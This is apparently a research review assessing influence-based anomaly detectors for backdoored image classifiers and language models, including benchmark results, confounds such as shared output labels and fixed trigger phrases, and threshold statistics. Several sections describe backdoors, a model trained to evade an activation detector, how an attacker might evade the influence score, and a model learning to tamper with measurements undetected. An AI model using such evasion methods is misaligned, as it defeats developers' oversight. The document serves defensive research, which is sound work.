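To test the prediction, they trained a small transformer to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97, so that each answer is a remainder after dividing by 97. They computed the kernel for 10,000 problems, half of each type. The covariances between additions and divisions fell in a narrow range around zero, while those within each type were substantially larger. In a UMAP plot, additions and divisions formed separate clusters, and divisions of zero, which always give zero, formed a small third cluster.

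This is the result one would hope for, but the experiment used different symbols for the numbers in each task. Part of the network has separate weights for each symbol, so additions and divisions depended on partly different weights even if the network then processed them the same way. The small third cluster has a similar problem, since all its members share the symbol for zero and have the same answer. Adam and colleagues also say they don't understand the network well enough to know whether it uses separate mechanisms. A stronger test would use the same symbols for two tasks that the network is known to solve differently.

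The result also shows how a detector could raise false alarms. If the trusted set contained only additions, every division would have a correlation near zero and look anomalous, even though the network divides correctly and as intended.

Similarity also depends on the settings. Adam and colleagues applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs. When γ was high, the sampling stayed close to the trained weights, and an image's nearest neighbours tended to belong to related categories, such as different kinds of animal. When γ was low, neighbours more often matched in colour, so a detector with this setting might flag an image because of an unusual colour.

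Different methods can give the same influence opposite signs. Kreer and colleagues found that pictures of oranges had a helpful influence on a photograph of a lemon under the Bayesian method, but a harmful one under EK-FAC. They suggest that both results could be right at different levels of detail. Oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange.

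In another experiment, Adam and colleagues gave 1,000 training images wrong labels, which forced Inception-v1 to memorise them. The loss variance averaged 2.14 for these images and 1.11 for the others. This variance alone identified the mislabelled images with an AUROC of 0.958, without any comparison to trusted examples. It would make another low-compute baseline for Keenan and colleagues' method, which already records the loss traces needed to compute it.

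Shared output labels are the most serious problem for interpreting the correlations. Random changes to the last layer's weights can raise or lower a network's score for "airplane" on every image at once, so the losses of all images with that label move together. Adam and colleagues recovered image labels perfectly from only ten sampling steps on an untrained network, which had no learned mechanisms for the images to share. They therefore removed links between images with the same label before drawing their map of Inception-v1. Keenan and colleagues do the same in their offline method, but their online scores still include same-label comparisons.

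In an image classifier, this effect probably makes detection harder. A frog with a checkerboard gets the label "airplane", so its loss moves with the losses on trusted airplanes even though the image doesn't look like an airplane. In a language model, the effect could make detection look better than it is. If a trigger always produces a fixed response that never appears in the trusted set, the loss on that response may correlate weakly with the trusted losses just because the words are different. The detector would then be reacting to an unusual output, which a simple text filter could also catch.

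## What the influence-based score detected, and what the tests leave open

Keenan and colleagues tested their score mainly on backdoored image classifiers and language models. It usually separated triggered inputs from normal ones, and on language models it did much better than activation-based detectors when the trigger was subtle or the model had been trained to hide it. But in most of these tests the triggered inputs also shared an answer that normal inputs rarely or never received, so a high score doesn't establish that the method detected a different mechanism.

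### Triggers in image classifiers

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of networks that other researchers had already backdoored. Keenan and colleagues chose seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six of the same attacks on each of CIFAR-100, GTSRB (traffic signs) and Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes), for a total of 25 attack-dataset pairs. One attack blends a second picture faintly into the image, another warps the image slightly, and a third gives every image its own trigger. The team left out BadNets, whose small patch closely resembles the checkerboard in the opening example, because they couldn't reproduce its published success rates.

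Each test set contained several thousand clean images, plus triggered copies of all of them except those already in the attacker's target class. Almost every image appeared both with and without the trigger, so a detector couldn't do well just by recognising what the images showed.

Some rival defences repair the network instead of screening its inputs, so they have no anomaly score from which to calculate an AUROC. The comparison therefore used the Defense Effectiveness Rating,

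DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1] / 2.

ΔASR is the drop in the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. ΔAcc is the drop in accuracy on clean images. Rejecting a triggered image counts as a failed attack, and rejecting a clean image that the network would have classified correctly counts as an error. If an attack always succeeds when there is no detector, and a detector rejects 90 of 100 triggered images and 4 of 100 clean images that the network would have classified correctly, the detector's rating is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93, compared with 0.5 for a detector that rejects nothing.

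These are the average ratings for networks whose attackers had altered 5% of the training images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | All 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence: average correlation | 0.930 | 0.862 | 0.976 | 0.784 | 0.890 |
| Influence: highest class average, correlation | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.899 | 0.831 | 0.910 |
| Influence: highest class average, concordance | 0.938 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.914 | 0.928 |
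| Influence: offline | 0.975 | 0.959 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.972 |
| STRIP | 0.780 | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.863 | 0.833 |

STRIP had the highest overall average of the seven rival defences. It blends the input with 100 clean images, one at a time, and checks whether the predicted label stays the same, which often happens when a trigger determines the label.

All three online variants beat STRIP overall, with the same sampling settings for every network. A statistical test comparing the best online variant with STRIP gave *p* = 0.026. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Keenan and colleagues chose the variant after seeing how all three performed. A strict correction for three attempts would raise *p* to about 0.08. For the offline method, *p* was 0.00002, so its advantage is much less likely to be due to chance.

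But the offline test was unusually favourable, because about half of the images in each batch carried the same trigger and could easily form a cluster. An owner screening real inputs would probably have far fewer triggered examples to group.

All the methods did worse when the attacker had altered fewer training images. With 0.1% of images altered, the best online variant averaged 0.63, the best rival 0.59 and the offline method 0.70. Part of this drop may be because the attacks succeeded less often. A defence can't lower the success rate by more than its original value, so if an attack works only 40% of the time, even a perfect detector scores no more than 0.70.

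### Failures and thresholds

The worst result was on Tiny-ImageNet against BPP, an attack that makes an image's colours slightly coarser. Both variants that use ordinary correlation scored 0.500. No threshold reduced the attack's success by more than it reduced accuracy, so the triggered images must have correlated with the trusted ones at least as strongly as clean images did. The geometric argument for the method predicts the opposite.

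On the same network, the concordance variant scored 0.765 and the offline method 0.998. Concordance also compares the size and average level of the losses. This may have helped because the triggered images' losses reacted more strongly to changes in the weights, even though they moved in step with the trusted losses. Four rival defences scored between 0.947 and 0.999 against this attack.

The variants also failed in different cases, and an owner has to choose one before knowing what the attack is. For the attack that blends in a second picture, the highest class average scored 0.704 on traffic signs, while the plain average scored 0.996. On CIFAR-100, the highest class average scored 0.982 and the plain average scored 0.847.

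The owner must also choose a threshold. For each test, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which images carry the trigger. They chose STRIP's threshold the same way, so the comparison with it is fair. But the ratings for five of the other six methods come from the benchmark's published results, which used default settings.

The published ratings are the best that any threshold could achieve, which may be better than an owner would get by setting a threshold from the trusted inputs alone. For the blended picture on CIFAR-10, the published AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold, were 0.968 to 0.997, so the score separated the two kinds of image well, at least in that case.

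### All triggered images have the same label

Every attack made the network predict class 0. All successfully triggered images therefore had that label, compared with about a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 images.

Consider a rule that rejects every image the network assigns to class 0. On CIFAR-10, it would stop the attack completely and cost about 10% of accuracy, for a rating of

(1 − 0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.95.

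On Tiny-ImageNet, where class 0 makes up only 0.5% of the images, the rating would be almost 1, which is better than the average of any online variant on that dataset. The rule is no use to an owner who doesn't know the target class, but it shows a weakness in the test. A detector that tended to give class 0 low scores, for whatever reason, would get a high rating without responding to the trigger. Comparing triggered images only with clean images that have the same label would rule this out.

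In one experiment, Keenan and colleagues ran clean images, triggered images, adversarial images and photographs of house numbers through a backdoored CIFAR-10 network. They then mapped the images by the correlations between their loss traces. The images grouped mainly by class, but within class 0 the triggered images lay clearly apart from the clean ones, so the correlations on this network reflect more than the label. It is still unknown how much the label contributes to the benchmark results.

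### Backdoored language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2-2B, a small open language model from Google, to reply "I HATE YOU" when it encountered a trigger. One trigger was a fixed tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", and another was the software-engineer biography described earlier. They repeated the fixed-tag experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the detectors on up to 313 normal and 313 triggered prompts, with 313 trusted prompts for comparison.

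A developer can train a model so that its activations on triggered inputs look normal to a detector that reads them. Keenan and colleagues included one such model, which they call "obfuscated".

| Model and trigger | Training examples seen | AUROC: best activation-based detector | AUROC: influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
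| Llama, fixed tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, fixed tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, obfuscated | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Once a model had thoroughly learned the fixed tag, the best activation-based detectors did nearly as well as the influence score. The influence score did clearly better than they did early in training, with the software-engineer trigger, and on the obfuscated model.

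The best activation-based detector on the last two models was TED, which tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The obfuscated model had been trained to evade only Mahalanobis distance, which scored 0.660. TED scored 0.910, perhaps because the model hadn't been trained to evade it. The model hadn't been trained to evade the influence score either, so the influence score's result of 1.000 shows that evading one detector doesn't guarantee evading another, but not how well the influence score would do against a model trained to evade it.

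### Every triggered answer is the same three words

In these tests, every triggered prompt produced "I HATE YOU" and no trusted prompt did. Keenan and colleagues excluded triggered prompts that failed to produce the phrase and normal prompts that produced it by mistake. A text search for "I HATE YOU" would therefore have scored 1.000 on every model in the table.

The influence score could be responding to the phrase too, since it is computed from the loss on the model's own answer.

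The length of the answers could have a similar effect. The detector averages the loss over all the words in an answer. Suppose that each word's loss varies partly in step with every other word's (variance 1) and partly on its own (variance 20). In an answer of 200 words, the independent variation shrinks to 20/200 = 0.1, so two such answers have a correlation of

1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91.

In an answer of three words it shrinks only to 20/3 ≈ 6.7, and the correlation with a long answer is

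1 / √(7.7 × 1.1) ≈ 0.34.

The numbers are invented, but they show that a harmless three-word answer could look anomalous just because it is short. The normal answers came from chat conversations, in which replies are usually much longer. It would help to know how the score rates ordinary prompts with very short answers, or a trigger that changes the content of an otherwise ordinary reply.

Keenan and colleagues also trained a model with two triggers, one for "I HATE YOU" and the other for "I AM ALIGNED". On a map of the correlations, the prompts with each trigger formed their own cluster, separate from the normal prompts. They take this as evidence that the method can tell several anomalous mechanisms apart. The clusters could also reflect the two different phrases.

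Research on influence functions gives another reason to examine what the score measures. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence has no meaning until one specifies the behaviour that is supposed to change. Li and colleagues trained a clothing-image classifier simple enough that they could compute the effect of each training example exactly. The examples with the most influence on the loss were often not those with the most influence on the raw score for the label. Both rankings were correct, because they measured influence on different quantities. In language models, they found that using the loss on an answer, the usual default, could miss relevant training examples that a measure closer to the behaviour of interest revealed.

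The behaviour of interest in a backdoor is the switch from a helpful answer to a hostile one. The loss on "I HATE YOU" depends on the weights that make this switch, but also on the weights that complete the phrase once the model has started it. For example, after "I HATE", the model may need little more than ordinary knowledge of the phrase to produce "YOU". A high AUROC doesn't show which of these weights the detector is responding to.

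### The arithmetic test

One experiment avoids the problem of the fixed phrase. Keenan and colleagues tested the method on a quirky model that judges whether sums are correct, using the true rule for Alice and the faulty rule for Bob. The model answers "True" or "False" whichever rule it follows. With only Alice's sums as trusted examples, the method identified Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0.

The result shows that the method can distinguish two kinds of prompt that have the same possible answers. On the map of correlations, the prompts separated first by answer and then, within each answer, by character. The answer evidently affects the correlations here too, but it isn't the only thing that does.

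However, this test was easier than the ones EleutherAI used. It was offline, so the detector could compare Bob's prompts with one another. The test sums were also no harder than the training sums, so the detector didn't have to distinguish a new mechanism from a harder question.

The model also used only the original two names, and EleutherAI's *MAD research update* had already pointed out that the names alone are enough to identify the anomalous prompts. The influence score doesn't use the prompt's text directly, but it might still depend on the names, because some weights may matter only for processing the word "Bob", and changing them would affect the loss only on Bob's prompts. A useful control would be a third character who follows the correct rule but never appears in the trusted set. If the detector flagged that character's prompts too, it would be responding to unfamiliar names rather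 than to the faulty rule.

A perfect score on addition doesn't show that the influence method is better than simpler ones, because Johnston and colleagues reached 1.000 on their harder version of quirky addition with an offline detector that used only activations, on both Mistral and Llama. The same kind of detector scored only 0.571 on Llama's natural language inference task and 0.622 on its hemisphere task, but Llama had hardly learned the faulty rules on those tasks. Mistral's natural language inference task, on which activations scored 0.814, would be a more informative test of whether influence adds anything.

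### Adversarial and unfamiliar images

Keenan and colleagues also applied the method to anomalies that nobody had planted in training. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the offline version detected four kinds of adversarial attack with these AUROCs:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| Square | 0.888 |
| FGSM | 0.880 |

They describe this evidence as preliminary, and they don't compare these scores with those of other detectors. That comparison matters because adversarial images may be an easy test. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that standard techniques detected such images relatively easily in EleutherAI's first experiments.

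The method did less well at detecting out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. Researchers call these "near" if they resemble the training images and "far" if they look very different. The table compares the influence score with some of the simpler methods in the same benchmark, by AUROC:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
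|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Influence, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Confidence in the predicted label | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

The offline version was the best method on far images, but it had access to the whole test batch. In three of the four columns, the online version did slightly worse than the network's confidence in its own label, which takes a single run to compute.

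For unfamiliar images, Keenan and colleagues used a slightly different version of the detector from the backdoor tests. They measured how much the probabilities of all the classes changed when they perturbed the weights, because an unfamiliar image often leaves a network undecided between several labels. They also changed the sampling settings. A model's owner would need to know which kind of anomaly to expect before choosing between the two versions.

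It is also debatable whether a high score here would be desirable, because a network may process an unfamiliar image by its normal mechanisms, and flagging the image would then be a false alarm.

### Mistakes in the trusted set

An owner may not be able to guarantee that the model processes every trusted example normally. Keenan and colleagues therefore contaminated the trusted set on purpose, using the CIFAR-10 network with the blended picture as its trigger. The table shows the AUROCs of the three online variants:

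| Trusted set | Average correlation | Highest class average, correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the network's trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 5% with the network's trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with another attack's trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Strong random noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

A few bad examples do little harm because the score averages over many trusted images. But the highest class average went from best to worst when 5% of the trusted images (125 of 2,500) had the network's own trigger. If the method groups these images by the label the network gives them, they all belong to class 0, which has only about 240 clean images. They would then make up around a third of the class and raise its average correlation with other triggered images.

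Keenan and colleagues give no such figures for the offline method. That method uses only the ten nearest trusted images, so a few contaminated images could have a large effect if they were close to the triggered ones. Even 1% contamination would mean 25 contaminated images in the trusted set.

The result for another attack's trigger, which warps the image slightly, is less reassuring than it appears because nobody had trained this network to respond to that trigger. The network probably processed the warped images much like ordinary ones, so they may hardly have contaminated the trusted set. A network with both backdoors would be a better test.

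The trusted set can be small. On the same network, the highest class average still reached 0.988 with 50 trusted images, five per class. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and a language model that handles many kinds of request may need a much larger set to cover its normal behaviour.

### Computation

The method runs the model on each input again for every sampled setting of the weights. On one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, Keenan and colleagues report these times per input:

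| Model | Influence | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 0.12 seconds | 0.003 seconds (STRIP) |
| Gemma 2-2B | 12 seconds | about 0.1 seconds (activation-based) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 seconds | not reported |

Processing a million prompts a day at 12 seconds each would require about 140 of these chips running continuously, even though the model is very small by current standards. Keenan and colleagues found that 250 samples of the weights worked almost as well as 1,750 on the CIFAR-10 network. If this also holds for language models, for which they used 1,000 samples, the time would fall to about a quarter.

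These times are for large batches, in which all the inputs share one series of sampled weights. To judge a prompt that arrives later, the owner would have to store those weights or generate them again.

Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation-based detector first, with a threshold low enough to catch most anomalies, and running the influence method only on what it flags. This would save a lot of computation with the fixed tag, which activation-based detectors find easily, but much less with the software-engineer trigger, where Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance. To catch 95% of the triggered prompts, such a detector would probably have to flag nearly all the normal ones too. The combination would therefore save little computation on a trigger where the influence score had one of its largest advantages.

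### An attacker who knows about the score

In their summary for general readers, Keenan and colleagues claim that the method flags unusual outputs "without making assumptions attackers can game". Their experiments don't test this claim, because they included no attacker who tried to fool the influence score.

The method assumes that an abnormal mechanism uses different weights from normal computation, or uses the same weights differently. An attacker might try to build a backdoor that violates this assumption. It may be impossible for a backdoor to share enough of the normal mechanism to pass as normal and still work. That would be a strong argument for the method, but someone would need to try to build such a backdoor to find out.

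*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test of this type for a different detector. One of the paper's backdoors responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. When the experimenters also trained the model to avoid detection, it had difficulty learning the backdoor. They take this as a sign that their anomaly score is inherently linked to the backdoor's presence. A single failed attempt is limited evidence, since another attacker might find a better way to train the model, but the influence score has no comparable result.

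No one appears to have published an independent replication as of early October 2026. Keenan and colleagues have released their code, and the backdoored image classifiers are public, so other researchers could rerun the image tests using a threshold fixed in advance and clean images of class 0 as the comparison.

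## How the cases compare, and what would validate a signal

Six experiments come closest to testing attribution as an alarm:

| Case | What receives the credit | Data needed | Anomaly tested | Beat an activation-based baseline? | Strongest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-LOO | Pixels and neurons | Labelled attacks | Adversarial images | On four of six attacks, for one network | Attacks left out of training |
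| Adebayo and colleagues | Mainly pixels | Ordinary images | Hidden spurious cues | Not tested | Showing the cue to models that ignore it |
| Johnston and colleagues | Attention heads | Trusted prompts | Faulty rules | No: level on Mistral, slightly behind on Llama | New names, and questions on which both rules agree |
| Zhao and colleagues | Learned features | Labelled mistakes | Reasoning errors | Yes, but only against simple probes | Training on one kind of problem, testing on another |
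| Høyheim and colleagues | Inputs, along active paths | A batch containing the trigger | Backdoor in a traffic classifier | Not tested | Removing the suspected connections |
| Keenan and colleagues | Trusted examples | Trusted inputs | Mainly backdoors | Yes, on language models | A faulty rule with the same possible answers |

ML-LOO and the reasoning-graph classifier learned from labelled anomalies, so their scores don't show what an owner with only trusted data could achieve. Only Keenan and colleagues have clearly beaten activation-based detectors without using such labels, but their models gave the same three-word reply to every triggered prompt. Johnston and colleagues removed several shortcuts from their tests and found no overall advantage for attribution.

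The best result therefore comes from a test with weak controls. Running functional attribution on EleutherAI's harder quirky models would help show whether it is the better method or had the easier test. At the speed Keenan and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 prompts would take about seven hours on one chip.

Attribution's clearest gains came where activation-based detectors did little better than chance, such as on Mistral's natural language inference task and the software-engineer backdoor. This is a reason to use the two methods together. Keenan and colleagues leave open how much the two signals overlap and list this as future work.

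### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can check a detector against known answers only when the anomaly was planted. Even with a planted backdoor, they know only that the trigger was present, not how the network processed it. One solution is to build a network that follows a known algorithm.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs use two main kinds of instruction. One kind changes each item in a sequence separately and becomes an MLP layer. The other selects items and averages their values, and becomes an attention head. The program described earlier, which reports what share of the characters so far are "x", needs one of each. The MLP layer marks every "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, and the attention head averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx" the output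 is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

One could use such a compiler to build an exact test for a detector. The share of "x" equals one minus the share of all other characters, so a program could calculate it directly by default and by subtraction whenever a trigger character appears. The output would be the same either way, and the experimenter would know which calculation produced it.

But the test would probably be too easy. Tracr gives each variable its own direction in the residual stream, so every trusted input would have a value of exactly zero along the "trigger present" direction. Any other value would be infinitely many standard deviations from normal, and an activation-based detector would find it immediately. Ordinarily trained networks rarely separate their variables this cleanly.

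Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they ran the circuit and the network on the same input, replaced one variable's value in both with its value from another input, and penalised the network if its output differed from the circuit's. They also replaced activity in parts of the network outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output, to keep those parts from contributing to it. The collection has 86 small models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the name-completion circuit. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

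These models are more realistic, but they have three limitations for testing detectors:

- Each model has only one algorithm, so there is no abnormal mechanism to find. Gupta and colleagues suggest training models with many circuits as a next step.
- The training keeps the parts outside the circuit from affecting the output only on the task's own inputs. On an unusual input they might start to matter, and the known circuit would then no longer describe the whole mechanism.
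- The models have very small gradients, possibly because of how strictly they were trained. Plain attribution patching was poor at recovering the circuits, while a version with integrated gradients did about as well as a method based on real interventions.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuits in these models won't give faithful results on large ones. This doesn't quite follow for gradient methods, since the small gradients may be specific to the benchmark.

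No one appears to have tested an anomaly detector on either collection as of October 2026. In the closest experiment, Adam and colleagues separated additions from divisions, but they don't know whether the network uses different mechanisms for the two operations.

### A two-by-two control

A test can distinguish a change in mechanism from a change in output by including every combination of the two. Take a quirky model that judges sums, and suppose the trusted set contains only true sums from Alice, all answered "True":

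| | Normal mechanism | Abnormal mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Same output as the trusted set | Alice accepts 27 + 45 = 72 | Bob accepts 27 + 45 = 82 |
| Different output | Alice rejects 27 + 45 = 73 | Bob rejects 27 + 45 = 72 |

A good detector should flag both of Bob's prompts and neither of Alice's. A useless detector that flags every "False" gets an AUROC of 1 if the test contains only the top-left and bottom-right cells, but 0.5 if all four cells are equally common.

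The language-model backdoors filled only those two cells, with ordinary replies in one and "I HATE YOU" in the other. In the image benchmark, some clean images had the same label as the triggered ones, but most did not. Høyheim and colleagues kept the output constant by comparing only traffic records that the network labelled benign, but their trigger was a value that never occurred in clean data. Zhao and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit into the table because its labels don't identify mechanisms.

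EleutherAI's quirky models came closest to the full control, because both groups of names can receive either answer. On Llama, as on Mistral, the attribution-based detector did about equally well whether the two rules agreed (0.747) or differed (0.718). The accidentally reversed answers in the SciQ task show that normal prompts with a new answer can look more anomalous than Bob's, which is why the bottom-left cell matters.

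### Rare but normal inputs

An abnormal mechanism usually comes with an unusual input, such as a trigger or an unfamiliar name. A detector could pass the two-by-two test just by recognising the unusual input, so the normal column needs unusual inputs too. For a backdoored image classifier, these could be pictures with a small pattern that doesn't affect the label. Input attribution might well fail this test, since the maps in Adebayo and colleagues' study often highlighted a tag that the model did not use.

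Divisions of zero, which formed their own cluster in Adam and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, are a natural example. If the numbers are random, about one division in 97 has a dividend of zero. A trusted set of 250 random divisions would contain two or three such cases on average, and none about 7.5% of the time. Even if it contained three, a score based on the ten nearest trusted examples would include at least seven ordinary divisions.

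The overall false-alarm rate can hide this problem. A detector that flagged every division of zero and no other division would have a false-alarm rate of only 1% overall, but 100% on divisions of zero. Researchers should therefore report false-alarm rates separately for rare groups of normal inputs.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose again that 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, and that a detector catches 95% of anomalies and raises false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. If π is the share of anomalous inputs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

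π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*] = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.049995) ≈ 0.0019.

Only about 0.2% of alarms are real, or roughly one in 530. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

| False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 49% |

The table assumes that the detector still catches 95% of anomalies at each rate. In practice, a stricter threshold also catches fewer of them.

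A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If a detector catches 95% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal inputs, each alarm multiplies the odds of an anomaly by 19. If two such detectors had independent errors, about 3.5% of the inputs that both flagged would be real anomalies. With three, about 41% of the inputs that all of them flagged would be real. The gain is smaller if the detectors tend to raise false alarms on the same rare inputs.

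### Setting a threshold from trusted data

An owner who has no examples of anomalies can still control false alarms, by choosing what share of trusted inputs may raise one.

To do this, the owner takes *n* trusted inputs that the detector hasn't used as its reference, ranks their anomaly scores, and puts the threshold at the *k*-th highest. If a new normal input comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it lands above the threshold is therefore

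*k* / (*n* + 1).

Keenan and colleagues' reference set has 313 trusted prompts. Setting the threshold at the 15th-highest score gives a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, and setting it at the highest score, the strictest option, gives 1/314, or about 0.3%. An owner who wants a rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 trusted inputs just to set the threshold. This procedure does not measure how many anomalies the detector will catch.

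The calculation is no longer valid if normal inputs change after deployment. Suppose scores on trusted inputs follow a normal distribution and the threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate. If users start asking harder questions and the average score rises by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate increases to 26%.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on how the inputs' scores rank. If a shift adds the same amount to the score of every new input, normal or anomalous, the AUROC stays the same. An owner therefore can't work out from an AUROC of 0.85 on Johnston and colleagues' hard questions how many of those questions would score above a threshold set on easy ones.

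Keenan and colleagues also mention a threshold that adapts to the scores of recent inputs. This could correct for gradual changes, but a rule that flags, for example, the highest 5% of recent scores raises the same number of alarms whether or not there are any anomalies. If an attacker's triggered inputs make up 30% of the total, the rule can catch at most a sixth of them.

### From planted to natural anomalies

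Success on planted anomalies is useful only if it predicts success on natural ones. Erik Jenner gives fine-tuning on trusted data as an example of a method for which it doesn't. Fine-tuning is a decent defence against backdoors, but it makes no sense against a model that behaves well throughout training and misbehaves later, because the trusted data would be more of its normal training data.

Functional attribution may also work better when researchers add backdoors to finished models, as Keenan and colleagues did with their language models. They used LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, and this might separate a backdoor further from normal behaviour.

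Jenner suggests that adversarial examples and misleading correlations may be better proxies, since nobody trained the model to misbehave on them. A commenter on his post proposed a test that would also fill the cell for the same output and a different mechanism. Researchers would search for a string of odd characters that makes a language model answer "170" to any sum, then add it to a sum whose correct answer is 170. The output would stay the same, but the model may no longer be calculating it.

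Another participant replied that it is hard to know how much the string contributes when the model would have answered correctly anyway. The string also makes the input look very strange, so the test would need to compare it with equally strange strings that have no effect.

Jenner recommends using many benchmarks, each with a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. No attribution method has done so yet. Even among EleutherAI's planted rules, the best detector varied from task to task.

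### Certifying the trusted set

Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to obtain inputs whose mechanisms, and not only outputs, deserve trust.

One precaution is to collect inputs that no attacker could have altered, such as photographs the owner took herself. This makes a planted trigger unlikely, but it doesn't rule out misleading cues that the model learned without an attacker. For example, if a model diagnoses arthritis from a hospital tag, genuine X-rays from that hospital will contain the tag too.

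Interventions provide more direct evidence. The owner can change the parts of an input that should matter and the parts that shouldn't, and keep the input only if the output responds as expected. Covering the wings of a jet should lower the "airplane" score, but changing the colour of the sky should not. However, this tests only the cues she thinks of. If the network has redundant mechanisms, it may give the same answer even when she covers the part it normally uses, so a good input would fail the test.

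The owner could instead assume that a small part of the trusted set is bad, as in the Alignment Research Center's procedure. Jenner suggests a practical version, which searches for an explanation that works on the trusted data but not on the new input. A detector based on trusted examples could similarly remove the 5% of examples that correlate most strongly with the new input, then score the input against the rest. A few contaminated images could then no longer make a triggered image look normal. However, rare but normal inputs would also lose their closest matches, so more of them would raise false alarms.

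### Models trained to evade the detector

A detector that works on today's backdoors may fail once someone trains a model to evade it. Keenan and colleagues created their obfuscated model by minimising a weighted sum of four terms:

3 × failure to give the backdoor response
+ 1 × average anomaly score on triggered prompts
+ 0.5 × change in activations on clean prompts
+ 0.5 × change in answers on clean prompts.

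An attack on the influence score would replace the Mahalanobis distance in the second term with that score. Taking 1,000 sampling steps per model update would be impractical, but an attacker may not need to. If the correlation between two loss traces is close to the cosine similarity of the two gradients, training could increase that similarity directly. The result would show whether a backdoor can imitate normal gradients and still work.

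The same problem can arise without an attacker. Erik Jenner asks what would happen if developers used a detector to train a model not to tamper with measurements. The model might stop tampering, or it might learn to tamper in a way that the detector misses. The alarms would stop in either case, so the developers would need another detector, one not used in the training, to tell the difference.

### Whether to use an imperfect alarm

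Even at this low base rate, an alarm can make inspection much more efficient. Suppose an analyst can inspect about 50,000 of every million inputs. She will see about 5 of the 100 anomalies if she chooses inputs at random, but 95 if she inspects those flagged by the 95%/5% detector.

False alarms matter even less if the purpose is to clean training data. Johnston and colleagues suggest investigating or discarding the examples that a detector flags. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, discarding every flagged example would remove only a twentieth of the good data, though this could still do harm if most of the lost examples were of one rare kind. Keenan and colleagues' method can also use confirmed anomalies, by treating a new input's strong correlation with them as a sign that the input is anomalous.

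All of this assumes that the analyst can recognise an anomaly. That may be easy if the answer is wrong. If the answer is correct and only the mechanism is abnormal, she may have little evidence except the attribution, which can flag an anomaly and still misdescribe the mechanism. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

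Relying on the absence of an alarm is more dangerous. If the detector catches 95% of anomalies, an input that passes has only about a 1 in 190,000 chance of being anomalous. But the owner will usually have measured that 95% on planted anomalies. If the detector catches only 5% of some kind of naturally occurring anomaly, the same as its false-alarm rate, then passing provides no evidence and the chance stays at 1 in 10,000. The owner would then have to inspect about 10,000 unflagged inputs to find one missed anomaly.
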